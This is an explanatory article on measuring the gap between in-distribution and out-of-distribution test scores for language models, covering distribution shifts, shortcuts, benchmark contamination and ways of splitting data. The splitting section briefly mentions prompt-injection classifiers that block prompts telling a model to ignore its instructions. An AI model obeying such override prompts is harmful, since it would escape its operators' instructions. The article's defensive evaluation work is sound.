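# Measuring how well pretrained language models generalise: in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets and the gap between them

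## What the two kinds of test set measure

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers judge it largely by how well it answers questions that were not in its training data, because a model that could only repeat its training examples would be of little use. Generalisation is the ability to handle such new cases correctly. The new cases may resemble the training data closely or hardly at all. For example, a classifier trained to sort kitchen appliance reviews into positive and negative might score 92% on other appliance reviews and 81% on film reviews. Researchers often treat this 11-point difference as a measure of robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance when its input changes.

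Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts the text in a very large general corpus, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a smaller set of task data, such as a few thousand labelled reviews. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the parameters. A user puts a few solved examples in the input before the new case, and the model answers by continuing the text.

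Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified more than 400 papers that test generalisation in natural language processing (NLP). They observed that researchers typically test a fine-tuned model on a random split of the task data, and that studies of prompting rarely examine how the test items relate to the training data. But "in-distribution" only has meaning relative to specific training data, and for a model pretrained on the web it is hard to say which data that is.

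### Two distributions and a subtraction

A joint distribution, written P(X, Y), assigns a probability to every pair of an input X and an output Y. For appliance reviews, the pair ("Broke after two days", negative) has a far higher probability than the same sentence labelled positive. It also has a higher probability than ("The second act drags", negative), because people don't write that about appliances. The distribution therefore covers both how often a text occurs and which label is correct for it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) defines a task as a space of inputs, a space of outputs and a probability distribution over the pairs.

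An in-distribution (ID) test set consists of unseen examples drawn by the same process as the training data under discussion. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set consists of examples of the same task drawn by a different process, often from another domain (a body of text with a common source, topic, style or medium). McCoy, Min and Linzen point out in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) that standard NLP test sets are ID because their makers generate them in the same way as the training set.

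With S for the score of one model on one metric, the quantity of interest is

ID–OOD gap = S_ID − S_OOD

and for the review classifier it is 92 − 81 = 11 points.

Older papers in statistical learning theory use a very similar name, "generalisation gap", for the score on the training examples minus the score on held-out examples from the same distribution. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the term this way, as do Johnson and Zhang (2023) in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), for example, follow the newer usage in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, where they discuss the difference between ID and OOD accuracy under the heading "Generalization gap". They trained models on arithmetic word problems with one to five steps of inference and tested them on problems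 with six to eighteen. After training with rewards for correct final answers, a Llama model with about a billion parameters solved at least 90% of the problems at every trained length, but only 27% of those with eleven steps or more.

A model can have either gap without the other, as two invented models show (scores in per cent, gaps in points):

| Model | Training examples | ID test set | OOD test set | Older gap (training − ID) | ID–OOD gap |
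|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 80 | 79 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 91 | 90 | 70 | 1 | 20 |

Model A has memorised much of its training set, but whatever else it learned works about as well on film reviews as on appliance reviews. Model B has hardly overfitted, yet it scores 20 points lower on film reviews than on new appliance reviews. Training on more appliance reviews would probably help A on new appliance reviews, but it might not help B on film reviews.

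### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and testing in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. This distribution factorises in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), where the bar means "given". Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one factor and keeps the other factor in the same product fixed.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X). Moving from product reviews to film reviews is roughly a covariate shift. The reviews discuss plots and actors instead of lids and batteries, but "I want my money back" is a complaint in both. Michel gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used on social media comments.

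Label shift, or prior probability shift, changes how often each label occurs, P(Y), while the texts within each label keep their distribution. For example, one website might publish four positive reviews for every negative one and another the reverse, though positive reviews read the same on both sites, as do negative ones. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found label shift when testing fake-news classifiers on news topics they had not been trained on. For a simple linear classifier, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Verma then drew random subsets of the test articles in which the share of fake articles matched that of a reference set, and F1 rose to 0.94. Most of the drop had therefore come from the changed proportions and a decision threshold that no longer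 suited them. DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, scored above 0.99 on ID articles but only 0.69 on the test articles after the same correction.

Concept shift changes P(Y|X), so the same text has a different correct label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is negative about software but positive about mascara. Michel mentions annotators with different conventions, and historically charged words such as "queer" that some speakers have reclaimed, where the toxicity of a comment can depend on who wrote it. Hupkes and colleagues call this third kind of shift "label shift", a term most other authors use for a change in label frequencies.

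Only concept shift changes what the right answer is. Under the other two kinds of shift, the two domains share the same label concepts, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes. A model that had fully learned the connection between text and label could keep judging correctly, so its failure to do so is evidence about the model. After a concept shift, a lower score may mean only that the correct labels have changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the extreme case, in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so nothing in the inputs could reveal the change.

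A pure label shift can change P(Y|X) when a text does not determine its label. Suppose "It arrived on Tuesday" makes up 2% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones. On a site with equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the reviews with this text are negative. On a site with four positive reviews for every negative one, two-thirds are positive. The best guess changes from negative to positive, although no reviewer has changed their verdict and "positive" still means the same thing. The textbook chapter points out that P(Y|X) stays the same if every text has one definite label.

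Whether a shift counts as concept shift also depends on what the input includes. If each review begins with its product category, "mascara: it doesn't run" and "software: it doesn't run" are different inputs, each with one correct label. Hupkes and colleagues describe this as a way to turn a concept shift into a covariate shift.

### Why a high ID score is compatible with a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it performs well on ID tests but fails on OOD tests, where the intended rule would still work. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or is neutral to it. From "The judge was paid by the actor" it follows that "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by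 working out who paid whom, or by using a much simpler rule and answering "follows" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", the simpler rule still gives the answer "follows", which is now wrong.

The example comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which counted how often the overlap rule works in MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset. Among training pairs with full overlap, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right on 89% of the pairs to which it applies. The exceptions are also too rare to noticeably affect a score. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so an ID test set of 10,000 pairs would contain six or seven exceptions, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. A second simple rule about negation would handle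 133 of the 261 exceptions, which have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

The same holds for tasks other than NLI. If two rules disagree on a share ε of examples from the training distribution, their expected ID accuracies differ by at most ε. Testing on more ID examples makes both estimates more precise, but it does not increase the difference between the true accuracies.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which ε is zero. Each of their 200 training examples consisted of two numbers, y − 2 and y + 2, with y as the answer, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit perfectly. The test then used pairs such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from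 2024, scored 65.3% when graded by the first rule and 34.7% when graded by the second. Because the training examples can't determine which rule is correct, the experimenters had to stipulate which they intended. In real tasks, too, the intended rule depends on what people expect.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned this model and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. The two scored 92.0% and 92.8% on ID pairs. On HANS, a challenge set of pairs with full word overlap, both got more than 99% right where the hypothesis followed from the premise, but only 39.2% and 45.1% where it did not, which is below chance. Nobody could have predicted these low scores from the ID scores. However, these are small models tuned on little data, and they did not always treat full overlap as entailment, since that would have produced 0%.

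Whether a model picks up the shortcut depends partly on how varied its training data are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tested models trained on rule-based problems in which particular tokens (the units of text a model handles) were paired, with varying consistency, with particular roles in the rule. The test reversed the pairing. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a perfectly consistent pairing failed, but those trained with a larger vocabulary coped with the reversal at every level of consistency.

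An OOD test exposes a shortcut only if the shift stops the shortcut from working. In Verma's corpus, all the genuine articles came from a single newswire and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier could do well by recognising house style. That difference in style remained when the test articles came from a different time period, and performance hardly fell. On LIAR, a separately built collection of short political claims, all three of the models Verma tried ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance (0.54 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5). Some of that drop may come from the change from full articles to short claims. But testing only across time periods would have shown a gap near zero and made the models seem robust.

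### The order of the steps

To measure the gap, researchers first decide which training data "in-distribution" (ID) refers to. They then split those data so that the ID test examples are new to the model and have no near-copies in training. Next, they choose out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets based on the kind of shift they are studying and the shortcuts they suspect the model uses. The gap is the ID score minus the OOD score, but researchers also need to check whether the OOD examples are just harder. The numbers of test examples and training runs determine how small a gap the experiment can detect, so researchers should fix both before running it. They compare models last, because models with different ID scores have different baselines for the gap.

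## Deciding which training data the test is compared with

The review classifier in the opening example was pretrained on a large part of the web, including film reviews, and then fine-tuned on a few thousand appliance reviews. Film reviews are OOD relative to the fine-tuning set but probably close to ID relative to the pretraining corpus. Calling them "OOD" is incomplete unless the researcher says which training data they are being compared with.

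### One model, several training distributions

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD separately for each training stage. If stage k draws its data from a distribution D_k, an input x is OOD with respect to that stage when it is unlikely under D_k, for instance when its probability falls below a threshold τ_k. The usual stages are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and post-training. Post-training often means reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A coding request in an unusual format may be ID for pretraining but OOD for the instruction data. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure on such a request to instruction-following rather than missing knowledge, so adding more code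 to the pretraining corpus would probably not help.

With reinforcement learning, the reference is the set of training tasks. Mordig and colleagues trained Llama on short word problems, so their longer ones were OOD relative to that training, but Llama's pretraining corpus may well have contained problems just as long. The examples in a few-shot prompt are another possible reference. If a user gives the model three appliance reviews with their answers and then a film review, there is a shift between the examples and the new case.

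Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments by where the shift occurs, which they call its locus. They distinguish five cases:

| Where the shift occurs | Example |
|---|---|
| Between training and test data | Researchers train a translation model from scratch on short sentences and test it on long ones |
| Between fine-tuning and test data | They fine-tune a pretrained model on the inference dataset MNLI and test it on the challenge set HANS |
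| Between pretraining and later training data | They train a general translation model further on medical text and test it on unseen medical text |
| Between pretraining and test data | They prompt a pretrained model with a new kind of question, without further training |
| In several places at once | They take two models with different pretraining, fine-tune both on one domain and test them on another |

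In the medical example, the test set is ID relative to the last stage of training and OOD relative to pretraining. A researcher who looked only at the last stage would call this an ordinary ID test.

Most of the experiments Hupkes and colleagues reviewed concern a shift between training or fine-tuning data and test data. When researchers prompt a pretrained model directly, they can only study the shift between the pretraining corpus and the test. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" if nobody has checked that it exists, and found that the share of such shifts had grown over the five years before their review. They suspect the cause is the spread of very large corpora, many of them unpublished. BIG-bench, for example, includes several tasks designed to measure generalisation, but the developers of the models it tested had not released the training data.

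### How pretraining affects the gap

Comparing the test data only with the fine-tuning data can mislead, even though those are usually the data experimenters have. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a fine-tuned model's parameters come from both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a drop in its score may reflect how far the test data are from the two sets of training data combined. Suppose the appliance classifier loses 3 points on film reviews and 15 on reviews in a trade journal for pump engineers. The pump reviews are closer to the fine-tuning data, since pumps are more like kettles than films are, but the classifier could lose more points on them because the web has far fewer pump reviews than film reviews.

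The same problem affects comparisons of training methods, because a method can shrink the gap just by preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining. Yu and colleagues cite image-classification experiments in which linear probing, which trains only a final layer and leaves the pretrained network unchanged, did better on OOD tests than fine-tuning the whole network. It also beat some algorithms designed for OOD generalisation. Researchers can remove the influence of pretraining by training every model from scratch, but this takes a lot of compute for large models, and the results may not apply to the pretrained models people use. Yu and colleagues consider the choice of a better procedure an open problem.

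In a study of tweets, the supposedly ID test set even gave the lower score. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, used Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009. Its makers labelled the 1.6 million training tweets automatically by their emoticons, ":)" as positive and ":(" as negative, and then deleted the emoticons. They chose the 359 test tweets by subject and had people label them. The two sets clearly differ, since a linear classifier using the internal representations of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could tell which set a tweet came from 91% of the time.

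Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 of the emoticon tweets. It scored 83.5% on other emoticon tweets and 84.1% on the hand-labelled ones. The scores with linear probing were 76.4% and 78.7%. The ID–OOD gaps are therefore −0.6 and −2.3 points. Vargas and colleagues conjecture that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to GPT-2's pretraining corpus, which would make the emoticon tweets the more OOD set.

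However, wrong labels could also explain the result. One tweet in the emoticon set reads "I'm crying right now, LOL! KUTNERRRR was the best!" and has a negative label. A model that correctly judges it positive loses credit. If a random share ρ of the labels is wrong and the model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = a − ρ(2a − 1).

If the true accuracy were the same on both sets, a label error rate of about 0.9% would explain the difference after fine-tuning, and a rate of 4% would explain the difference after linear probing. Chance is a third possible explanation, because the hand-labelled score comes from only 359 tweets and has a standard error of about two points. The study therefore shows that two sets can come from clearly different distributions without a measurable drop in accuracy between them, but it doesn't establish that accuracy was higher OOD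 than ID.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) sorted individual test images by how well pretraining had prepared an image classifier for them. They used DomainBed, a group of datasets whose domains include sketches, product photos and wildlife cameras. Their models started from a version of CLIP, which learns from captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Before fine-tuning, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the vector u of each test image and the vector v of its correct label, u·v / (|u||v|). They discarded the images with the lowest values, where many labels were wrong, and those with the highest, where the image often contained the label as text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if their similarity was above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if it was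 below.

They then fine-tuned on some domains and tested on another. CLIPood, the strongest single method, scored 84.7% on the in-pretraining images and 57.1% on the others. Part of this 27.6-point difference is due to difficulty, since the score of a model whose fine-tuning data included the test domain also fell, from 91.0% to 75.8%. The labelled object tends to be smaller in the images with low similarity, which would make them harder for any model. If difficulty lowered both models' scores by the same 15.2 points, the combination of weak pretraining and a new domain would account for the remaining 12.4.

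The label "in-pretraining" is also somewhat misleading. A high similarity means that the pretrained model already connects the image with its label, whether or not the corpus contained anything like it. Teterwak and colleagues also found the most similar pretraining image for each test image, but how similar the two images were predicted accuracy only weakly. Having similar material in the training data therefore does not guarantee that the model has learned what the test requires.

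### Searching the training data for the test

Training data sometimes contain the test itself. Leakage is information passing from test examples into training, and contamination is leakage in which test items, or close variants of them, occur in the pretraining or post-training data. Near-copies within a single fine-tuning dataset cause a similar problem. Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings, such as shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data derived from the test questions.

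Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the standard filters miss. They used Olmo 3, a model with published training data, and searched a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but from which a model could still learn enough to solve it. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same. To find such pairs, they turned every text into a vector and selected the training items most similar to each test item. A language model then judged up to 100 candidates per test item from each training dataset.

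Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Together, the standard filters would have removed 11% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, also appeared verbatim in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The developers have since corrected this error.

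The first two figures depend on the accuracy of the judge. In a sample labelled by hand, it accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But with 100 candidates per item, even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false match for 63% of items, assuming independent errors, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. The judge also missed up to 30% of one type of real duplicate, which biases the figures in the opposite direction. The MBPP result is plausible regardless of these errors, since many programmers have published code for such basic tasks.

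Spiesberger and colleagues checked whether duplicates raise scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and testing it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. Accuracy didn't rise on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scores close to chance there, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was confined to MuSR.

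They also trained models on a more realistic proportion of semantic duplicates, which they estimated at about 4 in 10,000 items in the corpus. This still raised accuracy on the held-out half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. Because they had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's own training data, the result is evidence that contamination could inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated any published MuSR result.

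The improvement on the held-out half matters for the ID–OOD gap. If a corpus contains duplicates of some benchmark items, the other items are unseen examples from nearly the same process that produced part of the training data. A benchmark chosen as an OOD test set is then an ID one, and deleting the items with known duplicates doesn't change that.

### Writing new test items

Few developers publish their corpora, so an alternative is to test models on items created after the training data was collected. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) mentions LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new problems for this reason. In computer vision, Yu and colleagues describe ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of objects taken from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, did much worse on ObjectNet, but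 the viewpoints and backgrounds may have contributed to the drop as well as the newness of the photographs.

Yu and colleagues point out that this protection is temporary, because later pretraining corpora may include the photographs or others like them. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a problem is new. A programming exercise published last month may be an old one in different words, and Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates more often for easier CodeForces problems. Comparing two models also requires items from after the later of their cutoff dates.

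Researchers can also write a new version of an old benchmark. GSM8K is a widely used set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of similar problems. Sharma and Chopra report that the accuracy of some models was up to 8% higher on the old set than on the new one. The two sets must be equally difficult, because lower accuracy on a harder new set would look like evidence of contamination.

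A lower score on an equally difficult rewritten version of a benchmark is good evidence of contamination, but equal scores don't rule it out. In the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of one half of the benchmark raised scores on the other half by just as much. It would probably raise scores on newly written problems of the same type by a similar amount, so the old and new scores would agree even though both were inflated. On MBPP, training on exact duplicates raised scores by 17 points on the duplicated items and 9 points on the rest, so a rewritten version might reveal about half of the inflation.

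### Using material that is rare in any corpus

In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra instead tested models on programming languages that hardly anyone uses. They wrote 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked for solutions in five esoteric languages, which their inventors deliberately made strange. Brainfuck has eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like play scripts. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests for its problem.

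Sharma and Chopra couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used the number of public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub as a proxy for how much training data each language had. GitHub has 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, about 340 times as many as for Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as for Shakespeare. They also argue that model developers have no commercial reason to add such rarely used languages in post-training.

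The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2% with any of five prompting methods, even though the prompts included documentation for the language. With Python as the ID reference, the ID–OOD gap was thus about 89 points. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but ran them as agents. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that took part in both studies, now solved almost everything (scores in per cent):

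| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 |

Averaged over the four languages, GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.9%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 11.3%. The two strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs that generated the required code, then tested and corrected the Python. This largely turned an OOD task into one in a language they knew well. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Even then, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with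 6.2% in the earlier study, so being able to run and revise programs evidently helped too.

The 89-point gap therefore depended heavily on the conditions of the test. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, but GPT-5.4 solved nothing in Whitespace when prompted and did best in Befunge-98. These languages are also difficult by design, and a human programmer who knows Python would struggle with Brainfuck however much Brainfuck code was on GitHub. The benchmark can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty without languages that are rare but easy. Sharma and colleagues are accordingly cautious in the later study, where they call the languages unfamiliar but don't formally claim that they are OOD.

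### Training a small model on a known corpus

Researchers can avoid guessing about the corpus if they build it themselves. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that were generated by GPT-4 and should contain practically no typing errors. They then added typing errors to a chosen percentage of the words in unseen stories, with at most one error per word and no change in word length. The model processed text one character at a time, so an error could not change how the text was divided into tokens. They could therefore increase the shift in steps, using the clean stories as the ID reference.

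They measured the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the percentage of misspelt words. When every word had an error, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text. This shows that a model's internal activity can change gradually with the known size of a shift, but it doesn't show how performance on a task changes.

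The results of this approach may not carry over to large models, whose pretraining data contain plenty of typing errors. Suresh and colleagues added the same kind of errors to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. With errors in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini still scored 68.8%, so fifteen times as many errors less than doubled its loss. Misspelt text as such can hardly be new to these models, although Suresh and colleagues treat these questions as OOD too. The small model's corpus is known, so researchers can check whether misspelt words are new to that model. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether they are new to the large models, because some errors may have removed information that a question needed, for instance by changing a technical term.

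### Whether "OOD" still means anything for web-scale models

A corpus of trillions of words may contain some text of every kind, in which case no realistic test would fall outside it. Suresh and colleagues say they began with TinyStories because it is hard to define truly OOD datasets for models with such extensive pretraining.

The objection is strong if "OOD" means that an input has zero probability under the training distribution. Even Shakespeare, with its 11 repositories, would then be ID for a model trained on one of them. But a difference in proportions is also a distribution shift, so distance can be a matter of degree. A corpus with hundreds of thousands of Python projects and a handful of Shakespeare programs has a very different distribution from a test set written entirely in Shakespeare.

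Measuring the degree is harder. Wang and colleagues' threshold on probability doesn't work well for whole texts, because almost any new thirty-word review, however ordinary, has a tiny probability under any corpus. In practice, researchers have to choose which features of the data to compare, such as the language, the topic, the format or the number of steps in a problem. They can also use the similarity of vectors. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the share of candidates that were real duplicates rose from nearly zero at the lowest similarities to between 60% and 85% at similarities above 0.8. Similarity is therefore a useful guide to contamination, but Teterwak and colleagues' results for images are a reason for caution about using it to predict accuracy.

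What researchers can say also depends on how much of the training data they can access. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. The review classifier's fine-tuning set is fully observable to its developers, while a commercial model's pretraining corpus may be unobservable to everyone outside the company. The developers can accurately report that the classifier scores 11 points lower on film reviews, which are OOD relative to its fine-tuning set, but they should add that its pretraining corpus probably included an unknown number of film reviews.

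## Splitting the data: random, grouped and whole-dataset holdouts

Companies often place a classifier in front of a language model to block harmful or manipulative prompts, such as those that tell the model to ignore its instructions. Developers typically train the classifier on thousands of prompts from many public datasets, each labelled "malicious" or "benign". To test it, they can hold out single prompts (rows), all the rows that derive from one question, a whole type of attack or a whole dataset. Test examples usually have less in common with the training examples when the held-out unit is larger.

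| What goes into the test set | Question the score answers | Leakage it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | How well does the classifier handle more prompts from the same mixture? | Near-copies, shared templates, shared authors and sources |
| Random rows, stratified by label | The same, with fixed label proportions | The same |
| Whole groups, such as all rows with one question | How well does it handle new questions from the same sources? | Whatever the groups share, such as a source's format and style |
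| Whole categories, such as one type of attack | How well does it handle a type of attack that was missing from training? | Templates and sources that the categories share |
| Whole datasets | How well does it handle prompts from a source that was missing from training? | Copies and collection methods that the datasets share |

Random, stratified and grouped splits produce in-distribution test sets, while holding out categories or datasets produces an out-of-distribution test set from data the researchers already have.

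### Random and stratified rows

In a random split, researchers shuffle the rows and set aside a fixed share for testing, often 10% or 20%. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the rows into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Either way, the score estimates performance on new rows from the same mixture. If the collection contains several versions of the same text, the score overestimates performance on future prompts that aren't versions of texts in the collection.

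For *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts, most of which combined one of 12 task templates and one of 48 short documents with a malicious or benign inserted instruction. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model often used for classification, on a random 90% of the training pool. The fine-tuned model classified the remaining 10% with 100.0% accuracy in all three training runs. Akhi suggests that overlap between the two sets may have contributed to the perfect score, since 70.1% of the held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Many of the test prompts therefore reused parts the classifier had already seen, although a shared opening doesn't reveal the label by itself, because the same task templates occur in malicious and benign prompts.

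A stratified split keeps the proportion of each label the same in training and test. This helps when one label is rare, because a random test set might contain very few examples of it, but it doesn't keep near-copies of training examples out of the test set. On all five text classification tasks in *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026), accuracy on stratified splits was within 0.5 points of accuracy on random splits.

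### The debate over random and standard splits

Many benchmarks come with a standard split, a fixed division of the data that every paper uses. Methods developed against the same test set for years may end up suited to that test set in particular. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, recommended random splits as a remedy. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers (programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on) on a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles. On the standard split, the taggers ranked in the same order as in the published results, and every difference between them was statistically significant. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than its closest rival, LAPOS, on only one of twenty random splits. On a re-annotated version of the corpus, it was never significantly better, and it scored lower than LAPOS on fourteen of the twenty splits.

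Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits, and Gorman and Bedrick's explanation points to a weakness in their own proposal. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and once in the test set. Shuffling sentences would split such an article between the training and test sets, so the tagger could learn the word from some of the article's sentences and be tested on it in others. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later proposed a statistical method for comparing models by cross-validation across several datasets.

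Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits give overly optimistic scores. On all seven NLP tasks they tested, scores were better on random splits than on new samples from similar sources, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from the following day. One task was to detect whether someone had swapped two adjacent words. On random splits, the classifier made 81% fewer errors than random guessing, but on text from another collection of books it made only 45% fewer. Random splits could also lead researchers to choose the wrong system. Removing the last layer of a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new articles.

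Søgaard and colleagues recommended testing on several independent samples. Where this isn't feasible, they suggested deliberately biased splits, such as putting all the longest sentences in the test set. They also tried adversarial splits, which make the test set as different as possible from the training set. Both kinds of split estimated scores on new samples better than random splits did, with a mean squared error of 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial ones, against 0.030 for random splits. But for four of the seven tasks, even the adversarial splits gave higher scores than the new samples did.

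The two sides were partly estimating different things. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know whether one tagger really beats another on text like that in the corpus, and repeated random splits are a reasonable way to test this. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how well a system will work on its users' text. They call their new samples "in-domain", but articles from another agency are mildly OOD. Both concerns are still valid, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists both leakage through random splits and overfitting to standard splits as reasons to distrust high scores.

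Adversarial splits have since become easier to make. Larson and Shah's software library offers more than a dozen methods, which lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points in their tests. However, as with the emoticon tweets, a clear difference between the two sets doesn't guarantee a lower score. On SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, one method produced two sets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy didn't drop. The method had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, and the sentiment classifier handled both about equally well. Another method lowered accuracy on the same dataset by 29.1 points. A drop in accuracy on an adversarial split is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how the two sets differ.

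### Keeping related rows together

A less drastic remedy for near-copies is to keep related rows on the same side of the split. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained safety judges, classifiers that decide whether a language model's response is harmful. They put 9,968 source prompts to as many as 16 models, using several prompting techniques and settings, and obtained 563,216 prompt-response pairs, an average of about 57 rows per source prompt.

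A random split of these rows would put nearly every test question into the training set as well. If a share q of the rows goes into the test set, a test row whose question has m rows in total has a probability of about

q^(m−1)

of having no other row with the same question in training. For q = 0.2, this is 4% for a question with three rows and practically zero for one with 16. The judge could then learn which questions tend to draw harmful responses and score well without paying much attention to the response itself.

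Jeon and colleagues therefore put all rows with the same question text in the same fold of a five-fold cross-validation, regardless of which model had answered or how. They used StratifiedGroupKFold from the Python library scikit-learn, which also kept the proportion of harmful responses similar in each fold.

Exact matching misses paraphrases, as it does in searches for contamination. Larson and Shah's library also includes a method that keeps near-duplicates together, but researchers still have to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates.

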